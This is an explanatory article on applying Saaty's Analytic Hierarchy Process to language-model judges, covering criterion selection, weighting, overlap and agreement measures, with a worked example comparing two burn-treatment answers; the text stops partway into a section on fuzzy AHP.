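# Using the Analytic Hierarchy Process to structure evaluation by language models, and how it compares with direct scoring

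## How the Analytic Hierarchy Process works and what a language-model judge does

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is a method for making decisions that depend on several criteria. Thomas Saaty, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, developed it in the 1970s. The user lists the criteria, compares them in pairs to set their weights, compares the options in pairs on each criterion, and adds up the results. People have used it for problems as different as allocating energy and buying a car.

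Since 2024, researchers have used language models to make the comparisons. The models use them to judge how good a text is, usually an answer that another language model wrote. Researchers call a model in this role a large language model (LLM) judge. It can work through a large test set without human graders, who are slow and expensive, and give reasons for each verdict.

The usual way to use a language-model judge is much simpler than AHP. The evaluator asks for one overall score or preference and accepts it. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object that this combines several dimensions of quality in a single step of reasoning. They want the judge to assess the dimensions one by one. Whether that produces better verdicts has to be tested, and the answer depends on what "better" means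 and on which part of the procedure causes any improvement.

### Three ways to question a judge

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn at home, and two models reply. Answer A explains in tidy numbered steps how to cool and dress the burn and when to see a doctor, but it recommends ice, which can damage the skin. Answer B correctly says to hold the burn under cool running water but gives no other advice.

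Under direct scoring, also called holistic scoring, the judge reads one answer at a time and returns one overall number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a single integer from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", after some step-by-step analysis. If answer A gets a 7, a reader can't tell how many points it lost for the ice or gained for the tidy steps, and the judge can weigh the three qualities differently for the next answer.

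The judge can instead read both answers and pick one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function that takes an instruction $i$ and two responses $r_m$ and $r_n$ and returns either $m$ or $n$. The judge gives no score, so B can win even if it is a poor answer. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), choices between pairs are central to collecting the preference data that developers use to align models, while scores for single answers generally suit tasks that need an absolute standard, such as marking a student's solution. Comparing pairs also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second.

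Finally, the judge can give separate verdicts on criteria such as correctness, completeness and clarity, which is called criterion decomposition. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts scoring guides ("rubrics") by how far they take this. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions independently, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the answer mentions running water. Decomposition does not remove position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge given a list of score descriptions treats it rather like a multiple-choice question and favours those at particular positions.

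How many answers the judge reads at once and how many verdicts it gives are independent choices, so they can be crossed:

| | One overall verdict | One verdict per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | Direct scoring | A score for each criterion |
| Two answers at a time | Plain pairwise comparison | AHP in its classic form |

Classic AHP differs from direct scoring in two ways, since it compares responses in pairs and judges them on separate criteria. If AHP wins an experiment that compares only these two methods, the pairing may be the reason rather than the criteria. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* by also testing pairwise comparison without criteria.

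### Reliability, validity and measures of agreement

A judge is reliable if its repeated judgements agree with each other, and valid if they agree with the truth, or with competent humans where there is no settled truth. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because in the burn example it would always choose the answer that wrongly sends the user to the freezer.

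Reliability is easy to measure by asking the judge the same question several times, swapping the order of the answers, and counting how often the verdict changes. Measuring validity requires an external standard, and the standards in this literature vary a good deal. He and colleagues used JudgeBench, a benchmark in which each question comes with two responses of similar quality and a trusted label for the better one. Lu and colleagues used student essays on whether college students should have part-time jobs and treated each writer's level of English as the ground truth. That standard is looser because a fluent student can argue badly, and a judge that marked the essay down for this would be scored as less accurate.

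Papers on LLM judges often use the word "reliable" loosely. He et al. present their method as a route to more reliable assessment, but they report agreement with JudgeBench's labels, which is a measure of validity. They also stored every response from the judge to eliminate sampling variance. This makes the experiment easy to reproduce, but it does not show how much the verdicts would change if the judge were asked again.

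AHP introduces a third property, consistency, which is easy to confuse with the other two. A set of comparisons is consistent if its members fit together. For example, if correctness is twice as important as completeness, and completeness is three times as important as clarity, then correctness should be six times as important as clarity. Saaty notes in *Hierarchies and Priorities*, the opening chapter of a book on the method, that someone may be very consistent and know nothing about the real situation. A judge's comparisons of burn treatments could be perfectly consistent, and the judge could still wrongly recommend ice.

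Most of the experiments measure validity by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as the yardstick. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) counts a tie or an unusable output as an error. It also reports "coverage", the share of pairs on which the judge reached a decision, and "valid accuracy", the accuracy on those pairs alone.

When there are many answers to put in order, Lu and colleagues use the concordance index. Write $f(x)$ for the judge's score of answer $x$ and $g(x)$ for the true score. Then

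$$C(f,g)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } g(x_i)>g(x_j) \text{ and } f(x_i)>f(x_j)}{\text{number of pairs with } g(x_i)>g(x_j)}.$$

The concordance index excludes pairs that are truly equal. Pairs that the judge scores as equal but that truly differ stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator, which can lower the index considerably. Lu and colleagues had 80 essays on part-time jobs, 20 from each of four levels of English. These form 3,160 pairs, of which 760 match two writers at the same level, so 2,400 count. If a judge tied on 30 per cent of the 2,400 and got 70 per cent of the others right, its valid accuracy would be 0.70 but its concordance index would be 0.49, slightly worse than random guessing. Breaking the ties at random would raise the index to 0.64 on average, although the judge would be no better at telling the essays apart.

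Direct scores are usually whole numbers on a short scale, so they tie more often than weighted totals with three decimal places, which rarely tie. When ties count as errors, a method like AHP can therefore do better than direct scoring just by producing fewer of them.

Some studies report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau is the rank correlation closest to the measures above. *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure* explains that it is the probability that a random pair is in the same order in both rankings minus the probability that it is in opposite orders. Without ties, tau equals $2C-1$, where $C$ is the concordance index. The same judge can therefore have a concordance index of 0.70 and a tau of 0.40, so comparing numbers across papers requires knowing which measure each paper reports.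 Spearman's rho, also common, correlates the rank positions.

### Saaty's hierarchy and scale

Saaty began with a contingency planning problem in 1972 and later used the approach to set investment priorities for Sudan. He published the mathematics in a psychology journal as *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977), and his book *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* followed in 1980. *Decision making with the analytic hierarchy process* (Saaty, 2008) describes AHP as a theory of measurement that relies on the judgements of experts. The 1977 paper likewise assumes that whoever makes the comparisons knows something about the relative values of the things compared, and that assumption needs testing when the judge is an LLM.

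*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) lists three principles of AHP: arrange the problem as a hierarchy, derive priorities from pairwise comparisons, and check the comparisons for consistency. The basic hierarchy has a goal at the top, criteria in the middle and options at the bottom. In Lu and colleagues' example, the goal is a good restaurant, the criteria are food, service and price, and the options are the restaurants in town. For the burn question, the goal is the better answer, the criteria are correctness, completeness and clarity, and the options are A and B. Saaty allowed more levels. In one of his examples, about the survival of a college, the levels from top to bottom are the college's welfare, forces, actors, objectives and possible scenarios.

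Each comparison asks which of two items has more of some property, and how much more. The reply goes on the Saaty scale. These are the labels from 1977 (later versions often call the top value "extreme"):

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance |
| 3 | Weak importance of one over the other |
| 5 | Essential or strong importance |
| 7 | Demonstrated importance |
| 9 | Absolute importance |
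| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Compromises between neighbouring values |

If correctness gets a 3 against completeness, completeness automatically gets 1/3 against correctness. The scale stops at 9 because psychologists found that people can compare only about seven things at once, plus or minus two, without confusion. It is far from obvious that the same limit makes sense for a language model. Saaty compared the 1–9 scale with 25 others on five problems with known answers, and on the whole it came closest to the truth. He also wrote that "a good judge gives good results by any scale including direct estimation", which is relevant to any comparison of AHP with direct scoring.

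### From comparisons to weights

The comparisons go into a square table, the comparison matrix, whose entry $a_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ says how many times more important item $i$ is than item $j$. The diagonal is all ones, and $a_{ji}=1/a_{ij}$, so $n$ items need only $n(n-1)/2$ judgements. Suppose that for medical questions correctness is 3 times as important as completeness and 5 times as important as clarity, and completeness is 3 times as important as clarity. With the criteria in that order,

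$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3 & 5\\ 1/3 & 1 & 3\\ 1/5 & 1/3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The task is to turn this table into a priority vector: one weight per criterion, adding up to 1.

If the true weights were $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and every comparison were exact, each entry of the comparison matrix $A$ would be $a_{ij}=w_i/w_j$. Multiplying row $i$ by the weight vector $w$ gives $n$ terms, each equal to $(w_i/w_j)\,w_j=w_i$, so the row sums to $nw_i$. For the whole matrix, this gives $Aw=nw$.

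Real comparisons do not fit together so neatly. In the example, 3 times 3 would make correctness 9 times as important as clarity, but the table has 5, and no set of weights can reproduce all three judgements. Saaty's way out was to read each row as several estimates of the same weight. The top row offers three estimates of the weight of correctness: its own weight, 3 times the weight of completeness, and 5 times the weight of clarity. Averaging them is a sensible compromise, except that with inconsistent comparisons the averages cannot in general reproduce the weights exactly. They can do so up to a common factor, and that gives the central equation of AHP:

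$$Aw=\lambda_{\max}w.$$

The vector $w$ is the principal eigenvector of $A$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. Perron's theorem guarantees that a matrix of positive numbers has such a vector, that all its entries are positive, and that it is unique once the entries are scaled to add up to 1. Saaty proved that $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $n$ when the comparisons are perfectly consistent and exceeds $n$ otherwise. AHP uses the excess to calculate the consistency ratio, which tests whether a matrix is coherent enough to use.

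Finding an eigenvector normally takes a computer. There is a shortcut that takes a pocket calculator: multiply the entries in each row, take the $n$th root, and divide each result by their total. This is the geometric-mean method. For the example the three rows give

$$\sqrt[3]{1\times3\times5}=2.466,\qquad \sqrt[3]{\tfrac13\times1\times3}=1,\qquad \sqrt[3]{\tfrac15\times\tfrac13\times1}=0.405.$$

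The total is 3.872, and the weights are 0.637 for correctness, 0.258 for completeness and 0.105 for clarity. By these weights, correctness is about 2.5 times as important as completeness and 6.1 times as important as clarity, while the original judgements were 3 and 5 respectively. The ratios differ from the judgements because the method spreads the inconsistency between the judgements across all the comparisons.

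Bozóki and Csató (2026) note in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* that the geometric-mean shortcut is exact for three items. If $w$ contains the geometric means and $t=\sqrt[3]{a_{12}a_{23}/a_{13}}$, each row of $Aw$ equals $1+t+1/t$ times the corresponding weight, as the eigenvector equation requires. Here $t=\sqrt[3]{9/5}=1.216$, so $\lambda_{\max}=3.039$, slightly above the value of 3 for a perfectly consistent matrix.

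With four or more items, the eigenvector and the geometric mean can give different weights if the comparisons are inconsistent. The difference is often tiny. In an example from *Hierarchies and Priorities*, a person standing by a lamp compares the brightness of four chairs. The eigenvector gives 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, and the geometric mean changes only the last figure, to 0.04. But the eigenvector's ranking can depend on how the question is worded. Asking "how much more important is $i$ than $j$?" should produce the same ranking as asking "how much less important is $j$ than $i$?". Bozóki and Csató reproduce a five-item matrix, consistent enough to pass Saaty's usual test, in which the two wordings put different items first. The geometric mean avoids this problem. It is also safer for pooling several matrices, such as those from repeated runs of one judge, because the eigenvector can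 rank the same item first in two matrices but a different item first in their average.

Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, recommended the geometric mean partly because it is easier to compute, but there is also evidence that it is more accurate. In an earlier simulation, reported in *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure*, they started from known weights, added random errors to the comparisons, and checked whether the geometric mean or the eigenvector came closer to those weights. With very small errors, neither method was better. Over all conditions, the geometric mean came closer in 58 per cent of cases under one kind of error and 62 per cent under another, and its advantage grew with the size of the errors. The eigenvector is still more popular, largely because Saaty recommended it. The choice makes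 no difference for a judge with three criteria, but with more than three there seems to be little reason not to use the geometric mean.

Saaty tested the method on quantities with known values, including the wealth of seven countries. The comparisons in that test were far from consistent. The United States was rated 4 against the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union 7 against China, which implies 28 for the United States against China, but that comparison was rated only 9. Even so, the method gave the United States 42.9 per cent of the total, against a true share of combined national product of 41.3, and the Soviet Union 23.1 against 22.5. China came out at 2.1 per cent, about half its true share. That is a good result for such rough inputs, but the people comparing countries presumably had some idea of the true values. There is no known value for how much more correctness matters than clarity,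 so the weights for an LLM judge can only be tested indirectly, by whether they lead to better verdicts.

### The burn question, worked to the end

The judge now compares the two answers on each criterion. On correctness, B is weakly better because of the ice, so A scores 1/3 against B. On completeness, A is strongly better and scores 5. On clarity, A is weakly better and scores 3.

With only two answers to compare, a ratio of $r$ to 1 gives them shares of $r/(r+1)$ and $1/(r+1)$. A ratio of 1/3 gives A a share of 0.25 and B a share of 0.75. Each answer's total is the sum of its shares on all the criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight.

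| Criterion | Weight | A against B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.637 | 1/3 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Completeness | 0.258 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Clarity | 0.105 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.453 | 0.547 |

For A the sum is 0.159 + 0.215 + 0.079 = 0.453. B wins, although A is better on two criteria out of three and its lead on completeness is wider than B's lead on correctness. (With a third answer in the comparison, the order of A and B could in some cases change, a quirk that critics of AHP call rank reversal.)

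Changing the weights can change the verdict even if the judge's opinion of the two answers stays the same. If the three criteria have equal weight, A's total becomes the average of its shares, 0.611, and A wins comfortably. If completeness and clarity instead keep their proportions to each other, the verdict switches to A when the weight of correctness falls below about 0.55.

*Hierarchies and Priorities* describes how Saaty's son compared three high schools on six criteria. School B scored 0.38 and school A scored 0.37, but he went to A, which was free, while B charged close to $1,600 a year. Three years later he compared the criteria again. By then he cared little about friends or vocational training and a lot about music. The schools' scores on each criterion stayed the same, but the new weights put A ahead by 0.40 to 0.36. His first set of comparisons had also failed the consistency test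 by a wide margin, and his father had protested.

### Two claims to keep apart

People who recommend AHP for LLM judges make two claims, and the burn example shows where they differ. The first is that a judge reaches more reliable or more valid verdicts when it considers correctness, completeness and clarity separately than when it gives one overall number. This claim doesn't require Saaty's mathematics, because a plain average of three scores would do. The fair way to test it is to compare that average with direct scoring.

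The other claim is that AHP's way of weighting the criteria and checking the comparisons improves the verdicts further. A test of the weighting would keep the judgements on each criterion fixed, change only the weights, as in the step from 0.453 to 0.611 above, and compare how well each set of verdicts agrees with the yardstick. The consistency check needs a separate test of whether verdicts from matrices that pass it are right more often than verdicts from matrices that fail.

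A study in which AHP beats direct scoring does not by itself establish the second claim. The whole gain could come from the criteria alone or from the pairwise format alone, and in either case a much simpler procedure would work as well.

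## Choosing the criteria

The burn example started with three given criteria. In practice someone has to choose them, and that choice can decide the verdict before the judge compares anything. If the list had left out correctness and kept completeness and clarity in the same proportion, their weights would have been 0.71 and 0.29, and Answer A, which recommends ice, would have won by 0.81 to 0.19. Careful weighting can't fix this, because a missing criterion in effect has a weight of zero.

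Direct scoring has an advantage when the list of criteria is incomplete, because the judge can still mark an answer down for a fault that nobody listed. He et al. used one set of criteria for each category of question in JudgeBench, and they warn that verdicts may be systematically biased if a set misses a key aspect of quality.

### Lists written by experts and by models

In traditional AHP, subject experts draw up the criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes experts' lists as often precise but limited in coverage. A model can easily write a new list for every question, but some of its criteria may be generic, overlap with others or reward the wrong thing. *CritLens* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a model draft the list and users then look for gaps and delete criteria that the model made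 up. People are hardest to replace when the standard is a matter of policy. For example, the owner of a health chatbot has to decide how firmly it should tell users to see a doctor, and a model can't infer that decision from sample answers.

Lu and colleagues left the whole job to the model. For each of their four questions they proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 10 of the 80 answers at random.
2. They formed every ordered pair of these answers, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 pairs.
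3. For each pair, they asked the model why the first answer was better than the second, and had it summarise two or three reasons. This produced about 225 reasons, many of them repeats.
4. They gave all the reasons back to the model, which ranked them by importance and frequency and returned the top 10.

Because the pairs are ordered, the model has to argue in one request that essay X is better than essay Y, and in another that Y is better than X. One of the two arguments will usually defend the worse essay. This does little harm if the purpose is only to find out how essays differ. But a model that must always give two or three reasons may invent differences, and the only safeguard is that invented reasons are less likely to recur.

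A model seems to write better criteria after reading sample answers. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Without criteria, it picked the better answer 55.6 per cent of the time. With criteria it had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9 per cent, which is worse than chance. Ties may be part of the reason, since two answers often both meet a generic criterion. With criteria it had written after reading sample answers, its accuracy rose to 66.8 per cent. In the three other combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge again did much better with criteria based on sample answers than with criteria based on the question alone, but slightly worse than with no criteria.

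Shen and colleagues then refine the list with a loop they call Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A model reads eight sample answers and proposes yes-or-no criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "gives correct first aid" might become "names cool running water" and "warns against ice". Two filters then remove criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and criteria that largely repeat others. The loop stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and accuracy with equal weights reached 70.0 per cent.

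The choice of sample answers affected accuracy more than splitting the criteria did. Accuracy was 70.0 per cent with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 57.4 per cent with samples from GPT-4o alone, and 54.3 per cent with samples from GPT-4o and a small Llama model. The last figure is slightly below the result without criteria. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting also carries a risk, because very narrow criteria may pick up quirks of the eight samples that have nothing to do with quality.

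### Criteria from documents and from past mistakes

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Doc2AHP* that criteria drawn from a model's general knowledge are often generic and superficial. Their system instead extracts criteria from about 20 expert texts on a topic, such as what makes a good family hotel. It converts each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers, so that paragraphs with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then builds a tree using Ward's method, a standard clustering technique that repeatedly merges the two groups of paragraphs whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. Starting from the top, the system splits each branch into at least two groups, up to a limit that users typically set between five and nine. A model names the criterion that the paragraphs in each group have in common, and the system drops names that have too little to do with the criterion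 above them.

The user can trace each criterion back to a text, which helps if someone has to defend the result. But the hierarchy also reflects what the documents emphasize. A quality that every author takes for granted, such as clean rooms, may never appear in enough paragraphs to form a group. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of clustering in only one scenario, ranking 20 hotels for families, and it added little. When they replaced clustering with plain summaries, NDCG, a score for ranking quality in which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.993 to 0.986 for the top five hotels and rose from 0.961 to 0.963 for the top ten.

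*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) doesn't use AHP, but it derives criteria from the judge's mistakes. The judge first gives overall verdicts on 1,985 pairs of answers for which the better one is known. From the pairs it got wrong, it writes questions of the form "If [condition], which answer better satisfies [property]?" For the burn pair, one might be "If the user asks for medical advice, which answer avoids harmful steps?" The system sorts the questions into 25 clusters, puts the most varied questions in each cluster first, and merges clusters that are effectively the same. When a new pair arrives, the judge picks the relevant clusters and answers their questions with A, B or "not applicable". The majority decides the verdict.

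This focuses the list on what the judge gets wrong, but a question can only direct the judge's attention, so a judge that believes ice is good for burns will get this question wrong too. The method also needs labelled pairs, and users have to rebuild the questions for each new judge or subject. The judges did no better with the questions than with their own overall verdicts. The weakest judge's accuracy peaked at three questions per cluster and then dropped slightly, which Lee and colleagues blame on redundant questions. But its best accuracy was the same, 66.3 per cent, when a stronger model wrote the questions.

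### Overlap and double counting

AHP's weighted total treats each criterion as a separate contribution. If two criteria measure the same quality, that quality counts twice. Suppose that the list for the burn question contains "level of detail" as well as "completeness", two names for nearly the same thing. The judge treats the newcomer exactly as it treated completeness. Correctness is 3 times as important as either, either is 3 times as important as clarity, and the two are equal. The geometric-mean method then gives these weights:

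| Criterion | Weight before | Weight after | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.637 | 0.520 | 0.250 |
| Completeness | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.833 |
| Level of detail | – | 0.201 | 0.833 |
| Clarity | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.750 |
| A's total | 0.453 | 0.523 | |

Counting completeness as two criteria raises its total weight from 0.258 to 0.402, and answer A now wins despite the ice. Each comparison is still as sensible as it was before. The consistency check won't detect the problem, because two copies that receive identical judgements are perfectly consistent with each other.

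*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) gives a similar example with equal weights. One answer explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, but it loses to a less informative answer whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. In the paper's method, the model that compares two criteria may declare a tie if the criteria overlap, which makes their weights equal but doesn't halve them.

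The list that Lu and colleagues obtained from GPT-3.5 for the essays on part-time jobs has the same problem. They scored each criterion 3 against every criterion below it in the ranking, which produces weights from 0.222 for the first to 0.031 for the tenth. Grouping the ten by subject, which is partly a matter of judgement, gives this picture:

| Subject | Criteria, with their rank | Combined weight |
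|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Clarity and Coherence (1), Structure and Coherence (6) | 0.296 |
| Analysis | Depth of Analysis (2), Critical Thinking and Analysis (8) | 0.226 |
| Evidence | Use of Evidence and Examples (3), Supporting Details and Examples (9), Use of Personal Experience (10) | 0.212 |
| Argument | Logical Argumentation (5), Argument Development (7) | 0.152 |
| Language | Grammar and Language Proficiency (4) | 0.115 |

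Grammar is the only subject with a single criterion, and it gets the least weight, although it ranked fourth. Yet the standard for these essays was the writer's level of English. The list also has no criterion for whether an essay answers the question or whether its claims are true.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) offers a reason to keep near-duplicate criteria. It has models play different roles and write criteria separately, so similar criteria from several models may be a sign of importance. That is plausible, but in AHP the weights are supposed to express importance, and duplicates change them in a way nobody chose. Lu and colleagues' ranking step uses repetition better, at least in principle, because a frequent reason can move up the list without appearing on it twice.

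In *DSGram*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between criteria for evaluating programs that correct grammar. An earlier scheme rated corrected sentences on grammaticality, fluency and preservation of meaning. Its scores for grammaticality and fluency had a correlation of 0.89, so Xie and colleagues merged the two. They also found that language models often rewrite more than they need to, and that the earlier scheme's scores didn't reflect this. In one example, ChatGPT needlessly changed "while" to "and", but its sentence scored 0.83, the same as the reference correction. Xie and colleagues added a criterion called "edit level" for whether the changes were necessary.

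A high correlation between two criteria is a reason to look at them more closely, but it doesn't prove that they are the same. Correctness and completeness probably go together in most answers, because good models do well on both. They don't go together in the burn answers, and merging them would hide the difference that matters. It is safer to merge two criteria only if it is hard to imagine an answer that does well on one and badly on the other in a way that matters to the user.

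### How many criteria to use

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of criteria, from 3 for three criteria to 21 for seven, 36 for nine and 190 for twenty. Asking about each pair in both orders to counter position bias, as Yang and colleagues do, doubles these numbers. The usual advice is to put at most seven to nine criteria under one heading. Like the 1–9 scale, this advice is based on human limits, but the growing number of comparisons is a reason to follow it when a model makes the comparisons too. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), which deals with training environments for cyber security, goes slightly over the limit. For simplicity, it keeps ten criteria in one matrix, which requires 45 comparisons.

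A longer list of criteria can be split into groups, which adds a level to the hierarchy. Twenty criteria in four groups of five need 6 comparisons between the groups and 10 within each, or 46 in total. Grouping also limits double counting, but only if near-duplicate criteria are under the same heading. If completeness and level of detail are under one heading, the judge weights that heading once, at 0.258, and the two criteria share that weight. A's total stays at 0.453 and B wins, as it should.

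Lu and colleagues tested how the number of criteria affects agreement with the yardstick by calculating the concordance index for every subset of their ten criteria, such as the 120 subsets of three. The average index improved as the number of criteria grew. Results for single criteria varied widely, and the worst often did worse than plain pairwise comparison. An evaluator without labelled answers can't know in advance which criteria are bad, which is a good reason to use several.

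The plot is weaker evidence that ten different qualities matter. Each criterion adds 3,160 essay comparisons, and averaging more comparisons reduces random error even if the criteria all measure much the same thing. A fairer test would compare ten criteria with one good criterion that the judge applies ten times in varied wording.

Shen and colleagues derive a formula that shows how overlap limits the benefit of a longer list. Suppose that $m$ equally weighted criteria each vote on which of two answers is better. Each leans towards the right answer by the same amount $\mu$ and has random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. Then

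$$P(\text{wrong verdict})\le\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right).$$

The last fraction is effectively the number of independent criteria. If $\rho$ is zero, it equals $m$, and every added criterion helps. If $\rho$ is 0.3, ten criteria are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 3.0, and no list can exceed 3.3. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate, and it assumes that every criterion tends to point to the right judgement, which the fall to 42.9 per cent puts in doubt. It still suggests that a few distinct criteria are better than many similar ones.

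### Checking a list before using it

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires that no answer lose marks for the same error under two criteria, and that the criteria together cover every aspect of a perfect answer. It also splits any criterion that joins several conditions with "and". Six of the ten criteria in Lu and colleagues' list have "and" in their names.

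One can test the first rule by adding a single fault to a good answer and seeing which scores fall. If adding a recommendation of ice lowers both "correctness" and "safety", the two criteria overlap. Correlations like those in DSGram, computed over a few dozen answers, will point to other pairs that may overlap. For these tests, the judge should score each criterion in a separate request. *Autorubric* (2026) warns that a judge conflates different qualities when it assesses them all at once, which could make distinct criteria appear to overlap.

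Coverage is harder to check because it requires knowing roughly what should be on the list. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares model-written criteria with human-written ones for the same question and counts how many are missing, redundant or made up. If no human list exists, an evaluator can collect pairs on which a person disagrees with the weighted total and ask the person why. If no criterion covers the reason, the list is missing one; otherwise, the problem is in the scores or the weights.

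Some criteria are useless or harmful even if they don't overlap with any others. For *Prosa*, a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a model write about 13 yes-or-no criteria per conversation and tested them on answers from 16 models. They removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, those whose verdict changed when they repeated the judging, and those that the two best models failed but the worst passed. This eliminated 34.9 per cent of the criteria, and the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking grew by 47 per cent.

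The wider gaps are less impressive than they look, because removing criteria that all models pass, or all fail, widens the gaps without changing the models' order. Removing 34.9 per cent of a list in this way would by itself widen the gaps by 54 per cent. The other two filters are more useful, because they find criteria that the judge applies erratically or that may reward the wrong thing. But the filter for misleading criteria relies on the overall ranking being right. If the two top-ranked models recommended ice and the lowest-ranked one didn't, the filter would delete a criterion that correctly penalises that advice.

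## Weighting the criteria, and whether the weights matter

AHP needs a weight for each criterion. These weights can decide which answer wins, as the burn example showed. They can come from the judge's comparisons, a ranking, data or human experts.

### Comparisons by the judge

In the method closest to traditional AHP, the language model fills in the comparison matrix in place of the expert. Xie and colleagues have it fill in a new matrix for every sentence in their tests of grammar-correction programs. They argue that human graders apply different standards to different texts. Preserving the meaning and avoiding needless edits matter most in a legal document or a set of medical instructions, while fluency matters most in casual dialogue. In the study by He and colleagues, all the questions in a category such as mathematics or law share the same criteria, and the model compares those criteria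 on the full 1–9 scale.

Setting the weights separately for each text is more flexible, but it is safe only if the judge sets them without seeing the answers. Xie and colleagues' procedure starts from the original sentence and its correction, so two corrections of one sentence could get different weights, and their totals would not be comparable. For example, burn answer A loses to answer B when both get the original weights, but A would win by 0.611 to 0.547 if the judge weighted the criteria equally for A and kept the original weights for B. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the model only the question and the criteria, and by using the same weights for every answer.

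The comparisons are also easier because the model only picks the more important of two criteria. Each choice enters the matrix as the same fixed ratio. If its choice changes when the criteria swap places in the prompt, the pair counts as equal.

*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* uses a single prompt to have a model simulate a multidisciplinary panel of experts and compare ten criteria. This is much quicker than recruiting human experts, but the simulated experts all come from one model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

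### A ranking turned into a matrix

Lu and colleagues did not ask their models to compare criteria at all, because the models tended to reply that two criteria were "almost the same" in importance. (The same models gave that reply about pairs of answers at most 2.1 per cent of the time.) Perhaps the criteria really were about equally important, in which case AHP would simply have returned equal weights. Lu and colleagues instead turned the model's ranking into a fixed matrix, with 3 everywhere above the diagonal and 1/3 everywhere below it:

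$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&3&\cdots&3\\ 1/3&1&3&\cdots&3\\ 1/3&1/3&1&\cdots&3\\ \vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ 1/3&1/3&1/3&\cdots&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With ten criteria, row $p$ contains $p-1$ entries of 1/3, a single 1, and $10-p$ entries of 3. Their product is $3^{11-2p}$, so the geometric mean of the row is $3^{(11-2p)/10}$. Moving down one row therefore multiplies the weight by $3^{-0.2}=0.803$.

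Lu and colleagues used the eigenvector, which for this matrix gives exactly the same weights. Subtracting row $p+1$ of the eigenvector equation from row $p$ leaves

$$\lambda_{\max}(w_p-w_{p+1})=\tfrac23 w_p+2w_{p+1},$$

so the ratio between neighbouring weights is the same all the way down, and the first row of the equation fixes it at 0.803.

The ten weights are 22.2, 17.8, 14.3, 11.5, 9.2, 7.4, 5.9, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 per cent. The top five criteria get exactly three quarters of the total. The weights would be the same for student essays, computer code or first aid, because they depend only on the number of criteria and the choice of 3. Choosing 2 would give weights from 17.3 down to 5.0 per cent, and choosing 5 would give 28.7 down to 1.6 per cent.

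The weights also differ a good deal from the comparisons that produced them. Every pair in the matrix is set at 3 to 1, but the resulting weights are 1.25 to 1 for neighbouring criteria and 7.2 to 1 for the first and last. No expert could have meant the comparisons literally, because if the first criterion is 3 times as important as the second, and the second 3 times as important as the third, then the first must be 9 times as important as the third, not 3. The matrix's consistency ratio, 0.11, narrowly exceeds Saaty's limit.

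Whenever Yang and colleagues' model ranks all the criteria without ties, their matrix has the same form, with their fixed ratio in place of the 3. They tried several ratios and found that accuracy improved once the ratio reached 2 and then stayed much the same, which suggests that the exact ratio matters less than the order of the criteria. Lu and colleagues' order reflects frequency as well as importance, so a criterion may have ranked highly just because it came up often.

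### Fuzzy comparisons

A judge that is unsure how much more important correctness is than completeness still has to give a single number in ordinary AHP. In fuzzy AHP it can give a range. He and colleagues represent each comparison by a triangular fuzzy number $(l,m,u)$, which consists of a low, a most likely and a high value. They also use the judge's stated confidence, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, to narrow the range:

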